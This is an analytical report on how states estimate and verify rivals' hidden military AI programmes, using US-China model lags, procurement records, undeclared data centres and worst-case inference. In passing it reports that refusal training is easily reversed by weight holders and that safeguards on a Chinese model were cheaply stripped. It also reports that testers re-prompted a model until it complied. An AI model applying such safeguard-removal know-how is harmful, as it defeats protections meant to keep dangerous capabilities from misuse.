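# Estimating and Verifying Hidden Military AI Programmes

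## What a hidden military AI programme is and why it is hard to see

A hidden military AI programme is work on artificial intelligence that a state directs for military or intelligence use, and whose existence, scale or capability it conceals from other states. Rival governments trying to estimate such a programme have some secret sources, but much of their evidence is public, such as a company's new model, a drone on parade, a purchase of chips or a paper in an engineering journal. None of this shows the programme itself, so analysts have to infer it.

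In September 2026, an American AI developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, could build complete cyber exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) on its own. It did so at about the level of Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable freely downloadable model so far. Both findings appear in a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. Anyone can download and test the model, so an analyst in Washington can know fairly well what it does, but the analyst can't learn from those tests what AI the Chinese military has.

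People associated with a cyber-intelligence bureau of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the bureau and the company, but gave no account of what the visitors discussed. The visits could have several explanations. The military may have a stronger, unpublished model, or it may run Zhipu's public one on a closed network. The visitors may have wanted software for a weapon, or computing capacity at a site that outsiders do not know about. Arguments about "secret military AI" often treat these possibilities as one, although each requires different resources and leaves different traces.

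Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, or weights (often billions of numbers), on large amounts of data until it performs well. Running it means using the trained weights to answer a question or steer a drone. Both take compute, which means the processing capacity, or the number of calculations, behind an AI system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the word for the physical computers themselves. Analysts often express AI chip capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that most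 Chinese laboratories publish theirs.

### Four kinds of hidden programme

A **secret frontier model** would be a general-purpose system, at least about as strong as the public leaders, that a military laboratory or contractor has trained in secret. Training one takes a lot of hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for large-scale AI work at thousands of AI chips running for several months, and a frontier training run can need far more than that. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the power demand of a site with 100,000 H100s at 150 to 200 megawatts. The site also needs staff nearby to make repairs. The same paper notes that when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days,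 about one every three hours, and that a common repair is to unplug an optical connector and plug it back in.

Data and testing reveal much less. The training text is largely the same as what civilian laboratories collect, and engineers test a language model by giving it problems indoors, where satellites cannot photograph the work. The main traces are therefore chips, electricity use and staff. A state with large civilian data centres can hide even these by developing the secret model inside those centres.

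**Secret military use of a public model** needs hardly any of this, only a few servers and a small team of engineers. According to IANS, Chinese procurement records include an October 2024 notice for Zhipu's models to run on a military office network, and a May 2026 request for four commercial model families to work entirely on an internal network without internet access. Such use is only partly secret, since the tenders are public but not the number of installations or how well they work.

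Data is the scarce input to military AI. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that an AI system's training data is what makes it unique, and they describe commercial laboratories adapting general models with military data. An army may be unwilling to send such data to a foreign company's servers. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, worked around this by having OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then training a domestic model on the summaries to run wholly inside military networks. Training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. The example comes from a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, published in Military Times as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026).

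The traces of this kind of programme are therefore mostly documents, and there are fewer of them once the model is in place. A downloaded model on an isolated network sends no queries back to its developer. The House committees found what the Chinese military wanted to buy, but they did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek, the model specified in one of the tenders. A distilled model inherits only selected abilities from its teacher and stays weaker overall, so many papers on distillation are good evidence of many narrow tools but poor evidence of a hidden frontier system.

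A **secret autonomous weapon** needs a different mix of resources. It is a drone, vehicle or vessel that finds and attacks targets without a human command. The chips on board are small. China's National University of Defense Technology published work in 2024 on shrinking an image-processing model until it could run on a drone and analyse live video with communications cut, and the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated maritime operations. The programme needs aerospace engineers and operators as well as programmers. It also needs sensor recordings of the weapon's intended targets, which someone has to gather in exercises or in war. Simulation covers part of the testing, but the weapon must eventually be tested physically.

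Outsiders can see some signs of these programmes. Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian report in *US, China race to build AI weapons as autonomous arms competition heats up* that American, Chinese and Russian operatives watch one another's factory lines, military displays and weapons deals. They add that no outsider can say clearly which country is ahead. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, Georgetown University researchers read thousands of PLA procurement requests and found projects for drone swarms that identify, track and jointly attack targets. But an observer at a parade cannot tell from the airframe whether the software inside can distinguish a tank from a lorry in bad weather. Monitoring large training runs would not help much either. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that rules which apply above a set amount of training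 compute, such as the 10^26 operations in a US executive order, do not cover narrow models built for one military task.

In verification, a **secret data centre** is called an undeclared site, meaning a data centre or laboratory that a state has not disclosed to those checking on it. It needs chips, power, cooling and technicians, but no data or tests of its own, and finding one does not reveal what runs inside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how a site's visibility depends on its size. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. At 1,000, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

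Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten write that outsiders cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to hide. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state might put such a site on the seabed, and concluded that it would more likely bury the site on land or disguise it as an industrial facility.

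The four can occur together. For example, a state could train a frontier model at an undeclared site and distil it into a drone's software. But evidence for one is not evidence for the others. An analyst can learn almost nothing about a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips from a tender for a few servers.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

A missile silo is large and immobile, and it has only one purpose. Other states can count silos without the owner's consent by using national technical means, which include their own satellites, signals collection and other remote sensing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes the strength of such checks to physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards, and finds no comparable way to detect an AI system's harmful effects in advance.

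Unlike equipment, a model is a file that someone can download once, adapt, rename and build into other products. The House Homeland Security Committee judges these derivatives far harder to trace than equipment. By March 2026, Luong writes, Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Counting copies would be of little use anyway, because making another costs almost nothing. This is why, as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains, efforts to detect misuse have concentrated on hardware. Chips can be counted, at least roughly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though ownership does not show how the chips are being used.

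That gap comes from dual use, meaning that the same technology serves civilian and military ends. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) divides dual use into distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one, and integration, which is how widely the technology is used across both the armed forces and the civilian economy. An article in War on the Rocks contrasts silos, which are easy to distinguish, with a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon in a plant full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Technologies that combine low distinguishability with high integration are the hardest to monitor, because a state must look harder to be sure of what it sees, and every closer look exposes more of what the other side has legitimate reasons to protect.

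General-purpose AI is close to that corner. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, follows the problem through four stages of a model's life:

- **Inputs.** Chips allocated to climate modelling could equally run simulations for strategic planning.
- **Capabilities.** A model that helps with medical diagnosis could be adapted to sort casualties on a battlefield.
- **Use cases.** Software tuned for commercial logistics also suits military supply.
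- **Deployment.** Much depends on which customers a company accepts and how openly it works with a defence ministry.

In practice, little separates commercial from military uses of AI. In *Moolenaar* (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on China alleged that Nvidia had given technical support for a DeepSeek model that the PLA then used in its own systems. If he is right, an outsider watching the chips or the engineers would have seen a commercial project.

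Hickey accepts that military use can sometimes be distinguished from civilian use. Converting a civilian model to military work can take research, special hardware, testing and time, and the more it takes, the more likely an outsider is to notice. Among the four kinds above, a weapon that needs flight trials is therefore easier to detect than a chatbot on an office network.

Capability can also change without any change in hardware. Expanding a missile force requires building missiles, but a data centre can load a better model overnight with no change visible to a satellite. Such changes can be inexpensive. Stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model takes a few thousand dollars of compute, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Better algorithms also lower the amount of compute that a given dangerous capability requires, so a site too small to matter one year may matter later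 without any new chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that nuclear inspectors never had to detect a violation from limited access to source code, chips or models, and that their experience offers no obvious analogue.

### Capability, intention and compliance

It is easy to confuse the question of what the rival has with the questions of what it intends to do and whether it is keeping its word. Each question needs different evidence.

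Capability is what a system can do, whatever its owner wants. A laboratory can measure the capability of an open-weight model by testing it directly. An analyst who can't test a hidden system has to estimate how likely it is to have a given capability, or assume it has the most dangerous capability that the evidence does not exclude, which is called worst-case inference.

Intention is what the state plans to do with the capability, and a purchase notice can be better evidence of it than a test score. In one notice of July 2026, the PLA specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training environment where personnel practise on computer systems, and asked for support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The notice is decent evidence of what the buyer wanted, but it does not show that the system performs well. Nor does it settle whether the training is for attack or defence,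 since defenders also train against simulated attackers. Misreading intention matters because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind.

Compliance is a narrower question that arises only where a state has made a commitment. Verification means checking whether a state's declarations are true and whether it keeps its commitments, and judging whether the evidence is sufficient. For large-scale AI, Baker and colleagues divide this task into checking that declared uses of compute are what the state claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. They also warn that proving compliance with a technical limit, such as a cap on training operations, does not show that the limit addresses the danger. A state could keep every promise about large training runs and still put a small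 target-recognition model on its drones. It could also break a promise by failing to declare a site that does nothing of military value.

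## What public AI milestones reveal about secret capabilities

Analysts estimating a rival military's secret AI capabilities often start from a visible milestone, meaning an AI achievement that anyone can observe, such as a model release, a test score or a weapon on display. For instance, an analyst in Washington may conclude from Zhipu's cyber-capable model that the PLA has a powerful cyber weapon. This inference takes four steps, and the analyst can go wrong at each.

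Suppose someone claims that the PLA has a working cyber weapon built on a model about a year ahead of China's best public one. The table lists the conditions that must hold for the claim to be true, with two sets of invented probabilities to show the arithmetic.

| Step | What has to be true | Middling guess | Alarming guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | Tests give roughly the right picture of the public model | 0.9 | 1.0 |
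| Better unreleased model | Someone in China has a model about a year ahead of it | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Military access | The PLA can use that model | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Working capability | The PLA has made it into a weapon that works against defended networks | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| All four | | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Each probability assumes that the steps above it hold, so the analyst can multiply them. The middling guesses give about 3 per cent and the alarming ones about 32 per cent, nearly twelve times as much. Each alarming guess is at most two and a half times the middling one for the same step, and a reasonable person could defend any one of them. The problem is choosing the alarming guess at all four steps. An analyst using worst-case inference goes further and concludes that the PLA has the weapon, because the evidence rules out none of the four steps.

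Analysts can also easily mix numbers from two different scenarios. If a military laboratory trained the secret model, military access is almost certain, but such a laboratory is less likely than a leading company to have got a year ahead. If a company trained it, the lead is more plausible but military access is less so. Combining the company's chance of a lead with the laboratory's chance of access therefore produces an estimate that fits neither scenario.

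### Models that exist before their release

The step from a public model to a better unreleased one is probably the easiest of the four to defend. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), companies tested and refined the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for months before releasing them. Companies also have commercial reasons to wait. A model that writes good code speeds up its developer's research, and selling it gives competitors the same help. In August 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, and the company did not intend to release it for months.

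In 2026 the gap was clearest in cyber work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability that April, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the Trump administration was still debating in June how to release two more Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That same month, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 drew praise for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own. A comparison of only the models on general release would have shown a close race but missed Mythos Preview.

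These are cases that the companies announced. Outsiders have no way to count the unannounced ones.

Even a released model can be weaker than the version its developer holds. Customers reach a closed model through the developer's interface, where the developer can monitor requests, filter them and ban users. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. Outside testers therefore measure the model and its safeguards together, and if the model refuses to write an exploit, they learn little about whether it could. The developer can run the same weights without the filters and can often undo the refusal training, which AISI notes is easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. A government that works with the developer might get this less restricted version.

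Safeguards hide much less of an open-weight model's capabilities than of a closed model's. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. American analysts can therefore see nearly everything a published Chinese model can do. Chinese analysts see less of what a closed American model can do, so on this point Beijing has better grounds for suspicion than Washington.

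Chinese developers may have models they have not published. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that China operates models outsiders cannot examine. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that China privately has very good ones. Neither named a particular model. They are right that outsiders can't see all of China's models, but Perez concluded that the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

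Delays are also ambiguous, because they might look like concealment when they have another cause. Zhipu reportedly pushed back its release calendar in late 2026, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters) attributes the delay to the company's loss of access to advanced chips.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between public American and Chinese models by how long ago an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware cited a newer Epoch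 comparison that put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

AISI tested only cyber skills, and its subject was open-weight models rather than Chinese ones, though both models it tested were Chinese. It gave them 70 short tasks, only eight of them at expert level, with five attempts at each. It also ran them through simulated company networks, including one that required a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier, and on the networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

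AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because the test used few networks and none had active defenders. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It warns that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. A joint British and American test later found that another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was well behind the leading American models at building exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

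A lag of "seven months" is less exact than it sounds. Epoch AI's score for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 was 144.6, with an uncertainty range of about 141 to 147. By Epoch's figures, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the width of that range alone equals about five months of progress.

The estimated lag also depends on the method. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. But at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. Such differences arise partly because scores rise in jumps as models are released, and trailing and frontier models seldom have equal scores. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that matching a trailing model to the next frontier model above it makes the lag too short, while matching it to the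 one below makes the lag too long. Its pseudonymous author, scaling01, prefers to fit smooth lines to both series and compare those.

Scores from a single date can give a different impression of the gap. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the leading American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart in April 2026. This is consistent with a lag of several months, since a small difference in score can take months to close. By late November, an index from the firm Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and China's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. The firm had changed its method in the preceding weeks, which may explain some of the apparent widening.

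All of these figures compare public models. The distance between the best models that exist in each country also depends on how long each side holds its models back. Let L be the public lag in months, A the time American developers wait before release, and C the time Chinese developers wait. If these stay steady, then:

lag between the best existing models = L + A − C

If both sides wait three months before making a capability public, Epoch's average public lag of seven months implies a hidden lag of seven months too. If the Americans wait six months and the Chinese one, the hidden lag grows to 12. An analyst looking for an alarming result could take Epoch's shortest lag of four months, assume that the Americans wait one month and the Chinese 12, and find China seven months ahead. Only the public lag, L, is measured. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the two waiting times, and they can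 determine who appears to be ahead.

Chinese developers' reliance on American releases makes a large hidden Chinese lead less likely. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American releases. Following includes distillation, copying efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved, and picking up ideas from blog posts. A secret laboratory can do all of this as well as a public one, but it has much less to follow once it gets ahead of everything the Americans have released.

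Theft is the main way around that limit. AI Frontiers argues that a rival that stole an American company's internal model would move at once from fast follower to the leading edge. In support, it notes that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and that a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Neither incident shows that China has stolen such a model, but a defender of the worst case can fairly say that a theft would not show up in any comparison of public models.

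### From a good model to a working weapon

Armed forces cannot always use the best model in their country. The Cipher Brief reports that Anthropic became the first company to put a frontier model on classified American networks, under a $200 million contract, but then refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A Chinese analyst who assumed that the Pentagon could use any American model as it liked would have been wrong.

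Chinese companies probably have less room to refuse the state access to their models. Perez points to the state's investments in companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and to the companies' legal obligations. The Pentagon put Alibaba and Baidu on its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026. These facts make access more likely, but they don't establish that a company has handed over a particular unreleased model.

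Even with access to AI, armed forces need years rather than months to turn it into a battlefield advantage, according to an article in The Cipher Brief, which concludes that a lead of a few months means almost nothing militarily. In the same article, Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, says programmes get stuck because a system needs clean data, secure computers and clear rules on who may use it, and has to fit into equipment that nobody designed for it. Most military AI also works only online, and an enemy would try to cut the connection. OpenAI supplies the Pentagon only through the cloud, so its models cannot go inside a weapon. A US Army project to build AI for units with poor communications, announced in March 2026, was still at an early stage.

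China has had similar trouble. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 in which PLA officers, defence engineers and academics described the obstacles to developing and fielding military AI. The articles predate today's models, but the people who wrote them had little reason to make China look weak.

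The counterargument is that China may now absorb AI into its military faster than the United States. Its government can fold civilian companies directly into military modernisation, while American procurement moves at what the Georgetown researchers quoted in The Decoder call a "glacial pace". Estes accepts part of this. He argues that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data, so a three-month lead in model quality can vanish.

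Both sides of this argument offer few measurements. The Cipher Brief does not support its claim of "years" with a count of programmes and their delays, and the case for Chinese speed relies on how the government is organised and what the PLA has ordered. Orders are weak evidence of speed. In November 2024, for example, the PLA invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters, in a review carried by Calcalist, could not establish whether anyone had supplied them.

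The delay between a public AI milestone and its military use probably varies by application. A cyber unit can start experimenting with a downloaded model within days, while a drone maker still has to run flight trials. An analyst who applies the cyber unit's timetable to the drone will expect it too soon.

### Washington's reading of DeepSeek

On 13 January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule meant to control who could obtain advanced AI chips worldwide. A week later DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese start-up, released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes American policy swinging that week from "extreme confidence" to self-doubt. The investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment (80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*), and Nvidia lost almost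 $600 billion in value in one day.

Much of this could be checked. Anyone could download the weights and see that R1 performed much like o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had unveiled four months earlier. R1 scored about 139 on the Epoch index, between o1-mini (about 137) and the full o1 (about 143). Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations, used to measure the size of a training run), about a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model. The famous $6 million training cost, however, was the company's own claim.

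R1 was also cheap to use, at about 4 per cent of o1's price. The low price came mostly from an efficient design rather than from DeepSeek selling at a loss to win customers. Goujon and colleagues note that Nebius, an outside company with no reason to subsidise DeepSeek, was offering the same model for only slightly more.

People in Washington and on the markets drew two larger conclusions: that China had caught up, and that chip controls had become pointless because a good model no longer needed so much hardware. Almost two years later, Chinese models were still about six months behind. Goujon and colleagues reject the second conclusion, arguing that other developers would use DeepSeek's techniques to train larger models. DeepSeek itself said that a shortage of chips was holding it back. The number of chips it had was unknown, and estimates varied widely.

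R1 was strong evidence about a public model, but not about a hidden military programme. It gave little support to the idea that a better secret model existed, since DeepSeek had published the weights and described its training in detail, which is more than OpenAI did with o1. The release also did not show whether the PLA had access to DeepSeek's models. Evidence on that came separately, from PLA tenders that named DeepSeek and from an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, which linked DeepSeek's models to the PLA's healthcare systems.

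The best support for the alarmed reading is that few Americans had heard of DeepSeek before it became the first company to release a rival to o1, even though it was publishing its work. If analysts could miss a laboratory that published openly, they could certainly miss a secret one. This is a good reason to widen the range of an estimate, but a poor reason to move the whole estimate to the top of that range. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian suggests that many people in Washington have since done roughly that. According to Qian, they still ask whether China has a secret advantage that benchmarks don't capture, and they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

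### Chinese fears for the missile force

Chinese researchers reason about the United States in the same way. On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published an investigation by Chris Buckley, who had read more than 100 recent studies by Chinese civilian and military researchers. According to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, the central fear is that AI could help the United States find China's nuclear missiles and destroy many of them before China could fire back.

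*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. The United States and Russia each deploy about 1,800 and keep thousands more in storage. China's deterrent depends on enough of its smaller force surviving a first strike, so China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it tested a long-range missile from a submarine.

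The Chinese researchers could observe fairly little. US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear missiles, has said it wants AI to improve its decision-making. American companies lead in advanced chips. Chinese analysts have also studied how American forces use AI to select targets in conventional operations, according to World Journal's *中620枚核彈頭難保？* The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran.

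Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the New York Times that China worries about an American strike the moment any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move. Such a strike would require sensors that see the weapon, software that recognises it, and something fast enough to hit it. Target selection in Iran is some evidence for the software, but it is still an inference that the whole chain works against a nuclear power's hidden launchers. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the Times investigation reports fears and forecasts. The investigation does not demonstrate that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, and it includes no official statement from Beijing.

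The most quoted number comes from two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, who wrote that AI and other technologies could cut American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is a scenario, not a measurement. It also concerns how quickly Washington could decide, which would not help it find a lorry hidden in a tunnel.

The fear also predates the models that now seem to justify it. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report that already raised concerns about American technology to track mobile launchers. The report argued that AI would put leaders under pressure to fire first if it made China's ability to retaliate less credible, even without destroying it. But it also argued that better reconnaissance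 could help by giving distrustful governments more reliable information about each other.

Saalman adds that such Chinese analyses draw on Western writings as well as Western technology. A hundred studies that share a few Western sources are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones. A Chinese journal can present an American forecast about finding missiles as a threat, and American readers may then take the Chinese worry as a sign that the threat is real.

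There are also physical reasons for doubt. In *Може ли изкуственият интелект да промени ядреното сдържане*, Carnegie Endowment researchers Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that even very good AI may fail to find a missile under a bridge or pick out a submarine from ocean noise. An attacker would then have to destroy hundreds of targets at once, with no room for error, against an opponent that keeps adapting.

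The Chinese researchers have a better case about the future. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* accepts that a disarming strike would fail today, but argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, allowing the leading country to build what it now lacks. Missile forces take years to build, so Beijing cannot wait for proof. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the New York Times that China has to assess whether, in extreme circumstances, the United States could use AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken its retaliation. China can prepare for that possibility as a hedge, without thinking it probable or believing that American AI can find its launchers now.

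## Estimating by the worst case and estimating by probability

Worst-case planning means choosing precautions that would still work if a dangerous possibility turned out to be true. A government can do this without believing the danger is real. In worst-case inference, the analyst reports that the rival already has the most dangerous capability the evidence does not rule out. The alternative to worst-case inference is a best estimate, which is a probability, or a range with a probability, based on all the evidence, including searches that found nothing.

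Suppose the evidence fits three possibilities. The rival's army may run only public models on closed networks, it may have a secret model about as good as the best public one, or it may have a secret model a year ahead of that. One analyst puts the chances at 70, 25 and 5 per cent (invented figures). Another uses worst-case inference and reports that the rival is a year ahead. The two reports might lead to the same precautions, because a planner can prepare for a 5 per cent chance, but only the first tells the planner how likely the worst case is.

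Worst-case inference assumes the worst that the evidence does not rule out, so it produces more alarming estimates when there is less evidence. An analyst who loses a good source may have to raise the estimate, even though nothing in the rival's laboratories has changed. Lin argues in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* (2012) that analysts exaggerate threats most when they have little information.

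Lin also explains that in a typical worst-case assessment of a cyber threat, the analyst assumes that the attacker has every weapon it could possibly have, each at full power, and never makes a mistake. The analyst knows much more about the defender, and so assumes it will perform at an average level. Together, these assumptions always make the attacker look stronger when the two sides are evenly matched.

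Real attackers make mistakes. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, even though a faulty random number generator slowed it down. Lin points out that nobody could have known about the fault without inspecting the code. Anyone who judged the worm by its designers' apparent skill would have overestimated how fast it would spread.

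### Two ways to assume the worst

On 19 May 2025 Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, spoke about Chinese AI at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He said China was doing better than Americans thought. "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," he said, according to The Washington Times (2025). "We should assume that at all times."

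A mild reading of the remark is probably right. Developers usually hold a model for months before releasing it, so China's best model on any given day is likely to be one that outsiders have not seen, as is America's. But this doesn't show how much better the unseen model is, or whether the military can use it.

The problem with assuming a hidden lead "at all times" is that no search, defector or captured document could ever count as evidence against one. Kuiken also wanted the United States to respond to China's progress by constantly racing and "pouring resources" into AI. He dismissed worries about setting off an arms race, saying one was already under way.

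*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025), published two months later on the Foreign Affairs website, makes a different argument, although it sounds similar. Its "worst" is a crisis that leaders should plan for. The essay recalls the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where policymakers could foresee many of the forces involved but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take. Chorev and Predd say that nobody can know with certainty how AI will develop, and ask leaders to be ready to change their plans whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it. This advice is consistent with thinking that China probably has no secret lead.

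RAND also practises this kind of planning. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants work out a response to an invented AI crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor. The exercises are useful even if every participant thinks the scenario unlikely.

People who plan for the worst case can come to assume it is true without deciding to. After the September 11 attacks, some American officials held that a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe called for the same response as a certainty, a rule known as the one-percent doctrine. The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* criticises the doctrine because people who accept an unlikely event as certain then dismiss contrary assessments as naive.

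One safeguard is to have different people estimate the threat and decide how to respond. CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates* treats the intelligence officer as the expert on the enemy, whose estimate the commander uses when deciding what to do. This division often fails in practice. Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of American estimates of the Soviet Union, that nobody directly asked whether policy should deal with the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. He thinks policymakers should have made that choice, but intelligence officers sometimes made it for them by leaning towards the most plausible worst case.

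If analysts don't say that they have estimated the worst case, planners may add a safety margin to an estimate that already contains one. Analysts have left worst-case estimates unlabelled since the Cold War too. The Butler Report, a 2004 British review quoted in *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, found signs that British estimates of Iraq's weapons had been made on a worst-case basis that was "not always declared as such".

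### The case for assuming the worst

Underestimating a rival and overestimating it are not equally serious mistakes. According to Garthoff, Cold War estimators believed that an estimate that was too low could bring disaster and defeat, while one that was too high would only mean too much insurance. A government that learns of a rival's AI weapon only when its own command network fails may have no second chance to prepare. It may also be unable to wait for proof, because some precautions take years. CNAS (2025) similarly argues, about AI more advanced than today's, that uncertainty does not excuse policymakers from taking precautions before it is too late.

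Rivals also conceal things successfully. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years when the United States discovered it in 2023. Until then, an American analyst could truthfully have said that there was no sign of it. States hide their most sensitive work most carefully, so the visible part of a rival's programme is a biased sample, and an analyst who treats it as representative will tend to underestimate the programme.

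Estimates are also limited by what analysts can imagine. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* observes that people found the break-up of the Soviet Union hard to imagine because it was so unlike the previous 50 years. The problem is worse with software. Lin points out that an analyst knows, without seeing an enemy tank, that it will not cross rough ground at 100 miles per hour. There is no comparable limit on a cyber weapon that the analyst has never inspected.

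Worst-case thinking can also help analysts find threats they would otherwise miss. Oleson (2015), in *The Catastrophe Method*, worried that cuts to intelligence budgets would let more threats go undetected. His method starts from consequences a country could not tolerate and uses them to look for concealed threats. An analyst who starts from the available evidence may never consider a threat for which there is no evidence yet.

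Perhaps the best argument for always assuming the worst is that a rival can't lull a government that does so. If a rival knows that analysts lower their estimates whenever they find nothing, it gains by hiding its work better. Estimating by probability also causes a problem at home because, Lin says, policymakers tend to find threat assessments useless if they contain a lot of uncertainty. An analyst who expects an estimate of "5 per cent" to be ignored may conclude that only a flat warning will prompt action.

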